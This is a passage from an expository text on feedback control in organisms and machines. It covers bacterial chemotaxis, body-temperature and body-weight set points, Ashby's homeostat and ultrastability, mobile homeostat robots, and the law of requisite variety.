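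People behave in the same way when they track a target. In a computer task that Cziko describes, the participant used a mouse or trackball to keep a cursor between two marks while the program pushed the cursor up and down with a disturbance he could not see. Over about 30 seconds, his hand movements correlated at −0.996 with the disturbance and at only 0.179 with the cursor he was watching. In similar experiments, Powers estimated the gain of the whole loop at about 30 or more, enough to cancel roughly 97 per cent of a disturbance.

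Cziko takes the low correlation with the cursor as strong evidence that what the participant saw did not directly cause what he did. That goes too far, because he could not have done the task with his eyes shut. In the proportional loop above, the action and the result have a correlation of exactly −1. The correlation falls to zero if the error sets the speed of the hand instead of its position:

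do/dt = k(r − y)

Over a long record, a quantity that fluctuates within limits has no correlation with its own rate of change. A loop like this one, whose action accumulates past error, uses integral feedback. It also removes the small offset of the proportional loop, because the action stops changing only when *y* equals *r*. With *d* at −10, the heater ends up adding 30 degrees and the room settles at exactly 20.

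Powers also applied the algebra to a rat that earns one food pellet for every *n* presses of a lever. If the rat keeps its total supply at *r* pellets a minute and the experimenter provides *f* of them free, it should press n(r − f) times a minute. With a target of two pellets a minute and ten presses per pellet, that is 20 presses a minute. Half a free pellet a minute should reduce it to 15, and two free pellets a minute should stop the pressing. Powers says that experiments agree with the predicted stop, and that animals press faster when each pellet requires more presses, except on extreme schedules, where the effort itself becomes a disturbance. The same feedback loop with the same target would then account for large changes in how fast the rat presses.

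### A bacterium that climbs a gradient

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food with a two-position switch. It has about six flagella, each with a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle and drive the cell forward in a run. When motors turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles on the spot, then sets off in a new direction.

Howard Berg and Douglas Brown measured these movements in 1972 with a microscope that automatically followed single cells. Their best-known figure, which Lecuit reproduces in the lecture course *Cellular Motility*, shows a normal cell making 26 runs in 29.5 seconds at a mean speed of 21.2 micrometres per second. Each run and the tumble after it took about 1.1 seconds on average. The mean tumble lasts 0.14 seconds. The cell cannot control which way it will point after a tumble. *Distribution of reorientation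 during bacterial tumbles* fits about 1,200 of Berg and Brown's tumbles with a simple model in which the cell's direction wanders at random for as long as the tumble lasts.

A bacterium that cannot steer can still climb a gradient of food by varying when it stops. Berg and Brown found that runs towards higher concentrations of an attractant last longer than runs in a uniform fluid, while runs the other way are about as long as usual. As a rough example, suppose a cell swims only straight up or straight down the gradient at 20 micrometres per second, for 1.5 seconds when going up and 1.0 when going down. It gains 10 micrometres for every pair of runs. Each pair takes 2.78 seconds, including two tumbles, so the cell climbs at 3.6 micrometres per second. Genetic and environmental differences in behaviour appear mainly in the lengths of the runs, according to BioNumbers' *Run-twiddle analysis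 of mutants swimming in a homogeneous, isotropic medium*, a summary of the 1972 measurements.

To lengthen the right runs, the cell has to detect whether the concentration is rising, which it does by comparing the present with the recent past. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed this in 1972 by rapidly mixing bacteria into a stronger solution of attractant. The new concentration was the same everywhere, so there was no spatial gradient to detect, but the cells stopped tumbling for a while, as if swimming up one. Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal Comparisons in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found that a cell in effect compares the last second with the three seconds or so before it.

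The comparison depends on two chemical processes that run at different speeds. In the faster one, receptors at the cell surface control an enzyme, CheA, which attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY. Phosphorylated CheY diffuses to the motors and makes clockwise rotation more likely, so its concentration is the control parameter of the whole behaviour. Attractant makes the receptors less active, so the concentration of phosphorylated CheY falls and the run continues. In the slower process, the enzyme CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active, and another enzyme, CheB, removes the groups. The number of methyl groups lags some seconds behind the attractant concentration and so serves as a record of its recent level.

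After a sudden rise in attractant, the cell returns to its original rate of tumbling even though the attractant is still there. Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler, in *Robustness in Simple Biochemical Networks* (1997), explained how it could do so without finely tuned enzymes. In a simplified form of their model, CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate V, while CheB removes them only from active receptors, at a rate of B times the activity *A*. The level of methylation *m* then follows

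dm/dt = V − BA

and stops changing only when A = V/B. The concentration of attractant does not appear in that result, so the activity always comes back to the same value. Yi, Huang and colleagues took the next step in 2000. The equation can be rewritten as dm/dt = B(V/B − A), which is the integral feedback of the tracking task, with methylation as the action and V/B as the target. They also argued that any system that adapts this exactly, whatever the values of its parameters, must contain integral feedback in some form.

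Integral feedback also explains how the cell detects a gradient. The loop cancels a constant disturbance completely but lags behind a changing one. If *d* rises steadily by *s* per second, the result stays s/k above the target while the rise continues. In the bacterium, a steady rise in attractant holds the receptors' activity below its resting value, so tumbling stays rare until the rise ends.

Alon, Surette and colleagues tested the model in *Robustness in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (1999) by making cells produce between half and fifty times the normal amount of CheR. Their resting tumbling rate and adaptation time changed a great deal, but the cells still returned accurately to whatever their resting rate was. Exact adaptation therefore comes from how the enzymes act on one another and hardly depends on the amount of each.

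The two-position switch needs a lot of machinery. *E. coli* has five kinds of receptor, which gather in clusters of thousands, and uses around 50 genes to build and run its flagella and sensing system. Some features of the body have little effect on how the cell swims. *Visualizing Flagella while Tracking Bacteria* (Turner, Ping and colleagues, 2016) reports nearly the same statistics of running and tumbling in cells of different shapes, lengths and numbers of flagella, although cells that migrate in swarms rarely tumbled.

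### Grey Walter's tortoises

W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built a machine called the "tortoise" around 1948 to find out how much behaviour he could get from very few parts. He described it in *An Imitation of Life* (1950). It had three wheels, a battery, and separate motors for driving and steering. Its two sensors were a photocell and a contact that closed when something pushed the shell, and two valves amplified their signals.

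The photocell sat on the steering column, so it always faced the way the front wheel was pointing. In the dark, the steering motor turned continuously, and the tortoise looped across the floor while the photocell swept the room. When light above a first threshold reached the photocell, the steering stopped with the wheel pointing towards the lamp, and the tortoise drove towards it. Close to the lamp, the light passed a second, higher threshold, the steering started again and the tortoise veered away. When the shell hit an obstacle, the amplifier became an oscillator, and the machine alternately pushed and turned until it was free.

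The tortoise approaches the lamp without any part of the circuit calculating where the lamp is, because the photocell is mounted so that a command to stop steering makes the tortoise move toward the light. If the photocell had been fixed to the shell, the same valves and thresholds would have sent the tortoise in other directions.

Long-exposure photographs, taken with a light on the shell, show the machines searching, approaching lamps and circling nearby. Walter also reported that a tortoise with a run-down battery would enter a brightly lit hutch to recharge. The weak battery reduced the amplification, so light that had driven the machine away before no longer reached the second threshold. The tortoise also carried a small lamp that shone only while the steering motor ran. In front of a mirror, the lamp's reflection stopped the steering, which put out the lamp and so started the steering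 again, making the tortoise flicker and jig.

In *Exploration and High Adventure* (2003), Owen Holland used Walter's papers, photographs and surviving hardware to reconstruct the machines' circuit. He confirmed that it could produce their main behaviours of searching, approaching light, turning away from it and getting past obstacles. Walter remarked that an observer might take the mirror dance in an animal as a sign of self-awareness, but the wiring explains the dance without self-awareness. Valentino Braitenberg later made this point more generally with his imaginary vehicles.

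### Simon's ant

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave the best-known argument that complex behaviour comes largely from the surroundings. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), he imagines an ant walking home across a beach. It knows roughly where the nest is, but it cannot foresee the ridges and pebbles and deals with each as it meets it. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, and Simon attributes most of that irregularity to the beach. He allows that an ant is complex at the cellular level, but thinks this detail may matter little to its path. He then extends the argument to people, while counting much of what they remember as part of the environment.

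The loop algebra partly supports Simon, since a simple controller's actions copy its disturbances. But what counts as a disturbance depends on the body. A pebble that diverts an ant makes no difference to a dog, and a ball would roll into the nearest hollow and stay there. The beach can shape a body's path only if the body responds to the ridges and then resumes its course.

Some irregular paths are not caused by terrain. Berg and Brown's normal bacterium made its 26 runs in a fluid with no gradient or obstacles. The same figure shows a mutant that cannot follow gradients making a single run lasting 7.2 seconds. The surroundings were alike, so the difference came from inside the cells. The normal bacterium's path takes a long list to describe because its motors switch at random.

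An experiment on real ants separates the body from the ground more directly. In *The Ant Odometer*, Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006) let desert ants walk 10 metres along a channel from their nest to food, then lengthened some ants' legs with stilts and shortened others'. On the way home, ants on stilts went about 15 metres before searching for the nest, and ants with shortened legs went less than 6. When the ants also made the outward journey on their altered legs, they judged the distance home correctly. The channel was the same throughout, and the tests differed only in the ants' stride length and whether it was the same on both journeys.

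### Regulation without a set point

In the heated room, the controller stores a target and compares it with the temperature. The bacterium's target is harder to find, because V/B is a ratio of two reaction rates and no molecule stores it. A system can even keep a variable steady through several loops, none of which has the final value as its target.

Suppose that one mechanism heats a body at a rate of 2(37.5 − T) whenever its temperature *T* is below 37.5 °C, and that another cools it at a rate of 2(T − 36.5) whenever *T* is above 36.5. The temperature stops changing when the two rates are equal:

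2(37.5 − T) = 2(T − 36.5)

This gives T = 37, with each mechanism running at a rate of 1, although no part stores the number 37. An outside heat load of 0.4 changes the balance to 2(37.5 − T) + 0.4 = 2(T − 36.5). The temperature then settles at 37.1, as heating falls to 0.8 and cooling rises to 1.2.

Between the two thresholds, heating minus cooling equals 4(37 − T). A single controller with a target of 37 and a gain of 4 would behave identically, so no one can tell from a temperature record which arrangement is inside. Engineers have built a related device, an analogue circuit with one effector, described in *Artificial homeostatic temperature regulation via bio-inspired feedback mechanisms* (2023). It settles at a temperature inherent in the system but not known beforehand. In Daisyworld, the imaginary planet that Andrew Watson and James Lovelock described in 1983, black and white daisies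 that merely grow best at certain temperatures keep the climate steady as their sun brightens.

### The dispute over body temperature

Many accounts of human physiology still describe temperature regulation as a thermostat. *Fundamental Concepts of Human Thermoregulation and Adaptation to Heat* (2020) places the thermostat in the hypothalamus, with a set point for core temperature. Fever is the best evidence for this view. As Cziko describes it, a person with a rising fever feels cold, shivers and reaches for blankets while already warmer than normal, then sweats when the fever breaks. These responses change together, as they would if a single target rose and later fell. *Thermal challenge and food intake* (2025) likewise treats fever as an upward shift of the set point.

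The main case against a single target for body temperature comes from *Thermoregulation*, in which Romanovsky (2007) argues that body temperature depends on largely independent loops. Each effector, such as shivering, sweating or the widening of blood vessels in the skin, has its own nerve pathway and responds to its own combination of skin and core temperatures. Behaviour depends more on skin temperature, and automatic responses depend more on core temperature. Nobody had found a network that computes an overall temperature and coordinates the effectors, though researchers had long assumed one existed. Romanovsky proposes calling the resulting temperature a "balance point".

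Imeri (2017), in *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, explains how the effectors could seem coordinated without a coordinator. Responses that use little energy, such as narrowing the skin's blood vessels, have thresholds close to normal body temperature. Those that use a lot, such as shivering, start only if the temperature keeps falling. Neither warming nor cooling responses operate between the two sets of thresholds. The overlapping loops in the example above are unrealistic in this respect, since opposed effectors seldom run together in a healthy animal.

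Independent loops can also produce a fever. If an infection raises both thresholds in the example by one degree, the balance moves to 38. The two accounts differ when thresholds move separately. Romanovsky reports that in the shock caused by bacterial toxins, the threshold for producing heat in the cold falls by about 2 °C, while the threshold for widening the blood vessels of a rat's tail falls by a few tenths of a degree or not at all. In the example, lowering only the heating threshold by 2 degrees would leave a gap from 35.5 to 36.5 in which the temperature drifts.

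Critics reply that an animal in shock has to keep its skin vessels narrow to maintain its blood pressure, so it cannot use them for cooling. Romanovsky answers that the thresholds still moved independently, even if there was a good reason for the response. His answer rules out a single controller that commands every effector, but a single controller that other systems can override remains possible.

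Mice that lack the hormone leptin keep a stable body temperature 1.5 to 2 °C below that of lean mice, according to the review *Leptin*. If their set point were lower, they should prefer colder places, where they could shed surplus heat. On a floor that ran from warm to cold, they chose the same temperature as normal mice, although in one study the lean mice preferred unexpectedly low temperatures.

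The loops do share some parts. Romanovsky himself reports that warm-sensitive neurons in the preoptic area of the hypothalamus start automatic defences against heat when their activity rises and against cold when it falls. In *Temperature as a Metabolic Signal Linking Neural and Endocrine Circuits* (2026), Mo, Kim and colleagues call this area a functional "comparator", but add that the activation thresholds of its neurons remain poorly defined. Damage to the preoptic area disrupts the automatic responses but largely spares behaviour such as seeking warmth, which is hard to explain if a single controller governs both. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* (2026) follows Romanovsky in treating each effector's threshold as its own set point. *Temperature modulates PVN pre-sympathetic neurones via transient receptor potential ion channels* (2023) describes the brain's coordination of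 these responses as unresolved.

Part of the disagreement is about the term "set point". Many physiologists use it simply for the temperature that the body maintains, and everyone agrees that a set point exists in that sense. The evidence is much weaker for a stored value that controls all the effectors.

### The dispute over body weight

Researchers have had the same argument about body fat for decades. Gordon Kennedy suggested in 1953 that the brain regulates fat by monitoring a signal from it. Leptin, discovered in 1994, is a plausible candidate because fat tissue releases it and mice that cannot make it become extremely obese. Leibel, Rosenbaum and Hirsch (1995) found that the body also resists changes in weight. People who had lost at least 10 per cent of their weight used 6 to 8 fewer kilocalories a day for each kilogram of lean tissue, and people who had gained 10 per cent used 8 to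 9 more.

Body weight can also be stable without a target. A heavier body uses more energy, so at a fixed intake, weight rises or falls until expenditure matches intake. If a person uses 25 kilocalories a day per kilogram, an intake of 2,000 eventually leads to a weight of 80 kilograms, and an intake of 2,250 to 90. Researchers call this a settling point. A settling point explains the rise in average weight where rich food is plentiful more easily than a firmly defended target does, but it does not explain the changes in expenditure that Leibel and his colleagues measured.

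It is also hard to infer what the body is regulating from food intake, because intake is part of more than one feedback loop. Mo and colleagues note that mice kept at 4 °C can nearly double their intake, and that heat production accounts for about 60 per cent of the energy they use.

Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011), in *Set Points, Settling Points and Some Alternative Models*, found neither the simple set-point account nor the simple settling-point account of body weight adequate. In one alternative they discuss, the body resists further weight loss below a lower limit and further gain above an upper one. Between the limits, weight drifts with food and habits. This range resembles the zone between the thresholds for warming and cooling, but the limits for weight may lie far apart and differ from one person to another, which makes them much harder to locate.

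## Ashby's homeostat and the search for a stable arrangement

The feedback loops described so far all correct errors because an engineer or natural selection connected them that way. If one part of a loop were reversed, the loop would amplify errors, like the faulty gas thermostat. Ashby therefore thought that fixed negative feedback left the main problem of learning unsolved, because an animal that learns has to find out which way to respond.

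One of his examples is a student at a compound microscope, which reverses the image. When the object appears to the right of centre, the student has to push the slide further to the right. Nobody is born with a mechanism for this reversed relation. Beginners are clumsy, but they become co-ordinated within a few days.

The right direction also cannot be fixed for each part separately. A train driver may close the throttle by bending his elbow, but if he crosses to the other side of the cab, the same movement opens it. Whether the signals to his arm are right depends on where he is standing. An automatic pilot connected to the ailerons in reverse would make every roll worse and keep doing so. Ashby wanted a mechanism that would change its own connections when they made matters worse.

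### Step-functions and ultrastability

Ashby's solution uses what he called step-functions, variables that stay constant for a time and then jump to a new value. The jump happens when the system reaches what he called a critical state, such as the current at which a fuse blows. A step-function acts on the other variables as a parameter does, so each jump gives them a new field, or typical way of behaving.

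An ultrastable system is a state-determined system with a large supply of step-functions. If their critical states surround the safe range of the essential variables, a step-function jumps whenever the present field carries the system to the edge of that range, and a new field replaces the old one. The jumps continue until a field keeps the system inside the range, so no part of the system has to identify a good field.

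### The machine of 1948

Ashby built the homeostat as an independent test of this reasoning. Ashby (1948) recorded in *Volume 11 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* that it worked in March of that year. The British Library (2016) describes it as a bulky machine made from military surplus parts.

The homeostat had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The magnet carried a wire that dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end. The wire picked up a voltage that depended on how far the magnet had turned, and a valve converted this voltage into a current. The current was zero when the magnet was central and grew as the magnet turned to either side. This current flowed to coils in the other three units and turned their magnets. That changed the currents those units sent back, so a push on one magnet could disturb all four.

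Each incoming current passed through one control that set its direction and another that set its strength. Together the two controls amount to a single number, aᵢₖ, the effect of unit *k* on unit *i*, which may be positive or negative. If xᵢ is the deviation of magnet *i* from its centre, and the water provides enough drag, the machine approximately follows

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + aᵢ₃x₃ + aᵢ₄x₄

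for each of the four units.

The operator could set these numbers by hand or leave some of them to stepping switches. Each of the four units had one switch with 25 positions, which gave 25⁴, or 390,625, possible arrangements. Ashby took the values for the positions from a published table of random numbers, so nobody had designed any particular arrangement. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and that unit's switch stepped to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back and the relay opened. The magnet's deviation thus represented an essential variable, with a limit at about 45 degrees.

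According to Time's *The Thinking Machine*, Ashby called the machine "comfortable" when its magnets were centred and "uncomfortable" when they were not. In the circuit, only a closed relay corresponds to discomfort and sets off a search.

### Recovering from a reversed connection

The simplest trial used one unit connected only to itself, so the magnet's deviation x followed dx/dt = ax. If *a* is negative, a displaced magnet returns to the centre, and if *a* is positive, the deviation grows until the relay closes. Ashby reversed the connection of a stable unit and the magnet moved away from the centre, but the first new switch position happened to be stable. He reversed the connection again, and three positions failed before the fourth brought the magnet back.

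In another trial he linked two units. He controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand, while unit 1's switch controlled the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. At first the pair was stable, and moving magnet 2 upward moved magnet 1 upward too. Ashby then reversed the manual connection. This made the pair unstable, unit 1's switch stepped once, and the pair became stable again. Now when he pushed magnet 2 upward, magnet 1 moved downward, because the switch had compensated for his change by reversing the other connection. When he repeated the reversal, the switch stepped three times before the pair became stable.

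A little algebra shows why the second reversal cancels the first. Suppose that each magnet on its own returns to the centre at a rate *s*, that *a* is the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, and that *b* is the effect of unit 1 on unit 2:

dx₁/dt = −sx₁ + ax₂

dx₂/dt = −sx₂ + bx₁

These equations are stable when *ab* is less than *s*². If *s* is 0.5, *a* is 0.6 and *b* is −0.8, then *ab* is −0.48 and the magnets settle. Reversing the sign of *b* makes *ab* +0.48, which exceeds 0.25, so the magnets' deflections grow. The switch then has to reach a value of *a* below about 0.31. If its positions are spread evenly between −1 and 1, about two thirds of them meet this condition. As with the engine-driver's elbow, whether a value of *a* is right depends on *b*.

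In further trials, Ashby tested the machine with complications he had not thought of when he built it. In one, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made a stable set of three units unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached an arrangement that was stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again because the new arrangement depended on it.

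Ashby also trained the machine. He wanted magnet 2 to move in the opposite direction whenever he pushed magnet 1. If it moved in the same direction, he forced a third magnet past its limit. After two punishments the machine gave the required response, and it did so again in the next two tests. The punishment only made the switches step and contained no information about the correct response. Ashby's rule determined which arrangement would remain.

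Ashby compared these recoveries with surgery on monkeys. Marina had detached two muscles that turn a monkey's eye in opposite directions and reattached them the wrong way round, yet after healing the two eyes still moved together. Sperry crossed the nerves to opposing arm muscles in a spider monkey, whose movements were badly uncoordinated at first but improved until they were almost normal. The operations suggest that a monkey's brain can reverse a response, but they do not show that it does so by random search.

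### What the threshold leaves to the rest of the machine

Each unit has one threshold, and its relay is either open or closed. A closed relay does not indicate which way the magnet has moved, which connection is at fault or which of the switch's 25 positions would be better. Finding a stable arrangement also depends on which settings the switches offer and how many of those settings are stable.

If a share *p* of the arrangements is stable and each trial is an independent draw, the first success comes at trial *n* with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and the average number of trials is 1/p. With the same relay and threshold, the machine would need an average of 1.5 trials if two thirds of the arrangements were stable, but 390,625 trials, or nearly two weeks at three seconds each, if only one in 390,625 were.

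In Ashby's example, 35 two-position step-functions are enough to supply a man with ten new fields every second, day and night, for seventy years, because they have 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, combinations of positions. Ensuring that enough of these fields are stable is harder. The chance of stability is a half for one variable acting on itself with a random strength. For two variables with four random connections it is a quarter, though it rises to three quarters if each variable on its own returns to its centre. Ashby tested larger systems by hand, case by case, using tables of random numbers, and concluded that a large system assembled at random is very unlikely to be stable.

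The length of each trial matters too. The switch may abandon a good arrangement if it steps before the magnet has time to return, but a bad arrangement may do serious damage if the switch steps too late. The homeostat's interval of two or three seconds suited the speed of its magnets, and another body would need a different interval.

The same theory shows how one number could set the goal of a complicated search. Suppose an ultrastable system keeps changing its arrangement until its input stays between 0 and 10, and a sensor converts an outside quantity *q* into the input 5*q* − 20. The search can stop only at an arrangement that holds *q* between 4 and 6. If the sensor's constant changes from −20 to +5, the required range for *q* becomes −1 to 1.

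Ashby applied this reasoning to sex hormones, arguing that two levels of a hormone would be enough to switch a mammal between two very complicated kinds of behaviour, because the complexity lies in the nervous system the hormone acts on. He added that natural selection had built the specific mechanisms that respond to the hormone by producing sexual behaviour. The hormone can therefore be simple only because these mechanisms evolved over a long period.

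### When many parts must succeed at once

A search that works with four magnets may take far too long with more. Ashby imagined 1,000 variables (N), each with a chance of one half (p) of becoming stable in any second. If they must all become stable in the same second, the average wait is 1/p^N, or 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds. If they become stable one after another, and each then stays stable, the average total is N/p, or 2,000 seconds. If they all search at the same time, and each stays stable once it becomes so, all will usually be stable within seconds.

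| How the 1,000 variables reach stability | Average time |
|---|---|
| All in the same second | about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another | about 33 minutes |
| Side by side, each keeping its own success | about 11 seconds |

Ashby printed about 8 minutes for the second case and half a second for the third because he multiplied by the probability instead of dividing by it, as his formulas require. The error doesn't affect his conclusion. He pointed out that crystals could never form if billions of molecules had to fall into place at once, but each molecule can join separately when it happens to arrive in the right position.

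The same difficulty arises when one arrangement has to suit several environments. In one trial, Ashby reversed a connection from time to time, so that the homeostat alternated between two environments. Its switch stepped past a position that was stable in only one of them and stopped at one that was stable in both. But if each environment accepts one arrangement in ten, and finding an arrangement for one environment takes a second on average, then finding one that suits three environments would take 100 seconds, and finding one that suits twenty would take about 3 billion centuries. An animal that needed one fixed arrangement for every situation in its life would never find it.

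### Partly independent subsystems

Ashby's remedy was to drop the assumption that every variable always affects every other. He considered variables that are constant part of the time, which he called part-functions. Thresholds produce such variables. A nerve cell, for example, stays constant while its input varies below its threshold. A constant variable passes no changes on, so when enough variables are constant, they form a wall between the active parts of the system, and each part can become stable without upsetting the other. When the variables in the wall become active, the two parts interact again.

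Ashby argued that if only *k* variables are active at a time on average, the whole system is about as hard to stabilise as one with *k* variables. In the example of the 1,000 variables, a group of ten would need 2¹⁰ seconds, or about 17 minutes, for all ten to become stable at once. A hundred such groups in succession would take about 28 hours. This is much slower than a thousand separate searches, but it allows the ten variables in each group to affect one another. The 28-hour estimate assumes that later groups do not disturb earlier ones.

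Ashby used the term "multistable system" for many ultrastable systems joined through part-functions. Such a system needs no special mechanism to adapt piece by piece, because if a small group of variables can stabilise quickly and the whole set only slowly, the small group will usually stabilise first.

The remedy also deals with the most obvious difference between the homeostat and an animal, which is that the homeostat loses its adaptation to one environment when it adapts to a second. If it returns to the first, it has to search as if it had never been there. A child who learns two times three does not forget two times two. Ashby worked out that a system can keep its first adaptation only if, while it responds to the first environment, constant variables separate the active variables from every step-function that changed during the second adaptation. Part-functions make this separation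 possible, but the argument does not guarantee that it will be there when an animal needs it.

Parker's experiment with a sea anemone shows two parts of an animal learning independently. He fed it from one side of its mouth, alternating meat with filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials, that side rejected the paper. When he moved to the other side, the anemone accepted both again and had to relearn the difference. The two sides could learn without disturbing each other, but they shared none of what they learned.

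Ashby imitated temporary separation on the homeostat by putting bars across two of the troughs, so that magnet 1 interacted only with unit 2 when it was on one side of its centre and only with unit 3 when it was on the other. The first arrangement was unstable with unit 2. The second was stable with unit 2 but not with unit 3, and the third was stable with unit 3 but not with unit 2. The fourth also failed, and the fifth was stable with both. The trial shows that parts that interact at different times can settle on a common arrangement, but it does not show a machine storing two adaptations and using each when required, as the child does.

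### Mobile homeostats

Ashby had suggested that a mobile homeostat could seek bright light if its critical states were set accordingly. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat* (2014), the computer scientist Steve Battle tested the idea on a simulated robot. Adding units lengthened the time the robot took to reach equilibrium, and removing connections between units shortened it. Both results agree with Ashby's argument about search time. Battle relates the effect of extra units to the law of requisite variety, Ashby's principle about how much variety a regulator needs.

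In the online version of *Ashby's Mobile Homeostat*, a visitor can repeat the reversal test by swapping the robot's eyes after it has settled. The robot's two units are not directly connected and affect each other only through its movements. According to the instructions, the visitor should reload the page if the robot gets stuck in a "degenerate cycle".

Battle, in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, then put the two-unit design into a physical robot. This extended earlier work by Franchi (2013) on a homeostat that moved with one degree of freedom. The robot had two motors and four light sensors, and it checked its essential variables every three seconds. If the light was too weak or a motor was stuck at its limit, it drew new connection strengths at random. An arrangement that lasted through 20 checks, or one minute, counted as stable.

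Battle found many stable arrangements, but in many of them the robot simply spun on the spot, since staying in one place is an easy way to keep the light constant. In the arrangement that he analysed, it circled the lamp about once every 6.7 seconds, driving backwards with the lamp on its right. The mathematics of one steady state shows how this worked. The left and right sensor signals, s_L and s_R, were about −0.47 and 0.91, and the motor outputs m_L and m_R had to satisfy

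0.7m_L = 0.10s_L − 0.72s_R

0.7m_R = 0.34s_L + 0.10s_R

The left motor therefore ran at full reverse, −1.0, and the right at −0.1, so the robot turned as it backed up. With the lamp on the other side, the equations have no solution in which both motors run in reverse.

The robot confirms that a random search with a crude criterion can produce goal-directed movement in a real machine, but the evidence is limited. Battle describes one orbit in detail and does not report how often the search ended in an orbit and how often in a spin. The spinning also shows a weakness in the criterion. A lower limit on light and a limit on each motor rule out some arrangements, but a robot can satisfy both limits by turning in place beside a lamp instead of circling it.

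Ashby knew that the homeostat's rule could keep odd arrangements, including some that avoid the limit only from one particular starting state. He expected small random disturbances to remove them, because a disturbance that pushes such an arrangement past its limit restarts the search. But disturbances would not remove an arrangement that made the robot spin on the spot if the robot stayed well inside its limits while it spun.

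### Blind search and inherited limits

Critics can object that animals do not search this blindly. In Ashby's definition of trial and error, a new trial differs from the last one but is no better. His main example from nature was Jennings's account of *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives attached in a tube. When Jennings surrounded it with a cloud of carmine grains, it first bent to one side. If the grains kept coming, it reversed the beating of its cilia, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke free and swam away.

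Jennings concluded that an injured organism keeps changing its behaviour until something relieves it, and Ashby thought that an ultrastable system would explain how. But *Stentor* usually produced its responses in the same order, starting with those that took the least effort. An animal that tries a short, ordered list of responses is not searching at random among all possible arrangements, because natural selection has already narrowed the options.

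Ashby also offered a proof that animals must contain step-functions. If a drug slows a frog's heart in every test on one day and speeds it up in every test the next morning, something that affects the heart must have stayed constant on the first day, changed overnight and then stayed constant again, which is how a step-function behaves. The argument is sound for state-determined systems, but it shows only that something changed. To conclude that the change came from a search, Ashby had to assume that the animal adapts by trial and error. He admitted that direct evidence of step-functions in living tissue was "almost entirely lacking".

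Ashby answered several other objections by saying that animals fail in the same places. A homeostat cannot learn to avoid a state that releases a powerful spring without warning, and animals fall victim to traps and to poisons whose first dose kills. Ashby wanted to copy the brain, so he counted shared failures as support. That is reasonable when the failure is distinctive, but almost any method of learning would fail if the first mistake were fatal. The homeostat's inability to improve gradually is a stronger objection, since puppies become steadier on their legs day by day. Ashby accepted that point and answered it with partly independent subsystems, which allow gradual improvement because some can succeed before others.

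A further objection is that the designer has done the important work in advance. In Battle's robot, ten numbers connect the inputs to the two units, and the search chose only four of them. Battle fixed the other six, along with the minimum light level and the length of a trial. He also converted the raw sensor readings into signals that depended only on the lamp's direction, and added separate routines for collisions and for straying too far from the lamp.

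Ashby argued that an ultrastable system needs much less design than an ordinary one. To stabilise a linear system of 1,000 variables, an engineer has to adjust at least 1,000 parameters. Ashby listed six requirements for an ultrastable system of any size, including that the essential variables are defined, that the system has step-functions, and that these change before the essential variables reach their limits. Genes could specify such rules once and repeat them throughout the nervous system. He suggested that natural selection could have built the arrangement gradually, since even one step-function that changed when an animal was in distress might improve the animal's chances of survival.

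This explains where the limits could come from without a designer, but it means that evolution, rather than the search, accounts for much of the goal-directed behaviour. A case Ashby used shows how much depends on the limits. Boyd and Nie had described a seven-year-old girl who was healthy in almost every respect but could not feel pain. At the seaside she crawled on rocks until the skin was gone from her hands and knees, and at home her mother several times smelt burning and found her leaning against the hot stove. She had the muscles and nervous system to move away, but the burn did not produce the signal that would have made her change what she was doing.

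## How much information a small control signal can carry

The homeostat's relay and a thermostat's switch each have two positions, so each can carry only one bit of information at a time. They still keep magnets centred and houses warm through many different disturbances. In his 1956 book, Ashby worked out how much a control of a given size can achieve.

He began with how a regulator affects information. Suppose a buyer tests two water baths for a day under similar disturbances and compares their temperature records. The better bath has the flatter record, and the buyer can learn nothing from it about what heated or cooled the bath. A regulator keeps variety in the disturbances from producing variety in the regulated variable, and both amounts of variety can be measured in bits.

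### The law of requisite variety

Ashby described regulation as a game played on a table. The disturbance sets the row, the regulator selects a column based on that row, and the entry where they cross is the outcome. The regulator's task is to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible.

Suppose 16 kinds of weather would leave an unheated room at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 16 °C. The heater is either off or on, and adds 8 degrees when on. If the controller turns it on in the eight colder kinds of weather and leaves it off in the eight warmer ones, the room ends at one of eight temperatures, from 9 to 16 °C. No other way of using this heater leaves fewer than eight possible temperatures.

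With the heater off, each kind of weather leads to a different temperature, and the same is true with the heater on. Each setting can therefore produce a given temperature in only one kind of weather, so the two settings together can produce it in at most two. Sixteen kinds of weather must then lead to at least 16/2 = 8 temperatures. In general, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes if each response turns different disturbances into different outcomes.

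Logarithms to base 2 turn the division into a subtraction:

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

Here V_O, V_D and V_R are the varieties of the outcomes, disturbances and responses in bits. The weather has four bits of variety and the heater has one, so the outcomes have at least three bits, or eight possible temperatures. Ashby summed this up as "only variety can destroy variety" and named it the law of requisite variety.

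Variety measures the number of outcomes but not how far apart they are. A heater that adds only 1 degree can also reduce the 16 temperatures to eight, by raising every odd temperature to the next even one. The room could still be anywhere from 2 to 16 °C, so it would be poorly regulated.

The responses also have to vary in step with the disturbances. Ashby covered this with a version of the law that uses entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable in bits. For a variable whose values have probabilities *p*, the entropy *H* is the sum of −p log₂ p, which gives 4 bits for 16 equally likely kinds of weather. With *D* for the disturbance, *R* for the response and *E* for the outcome, the law becomes

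H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)]

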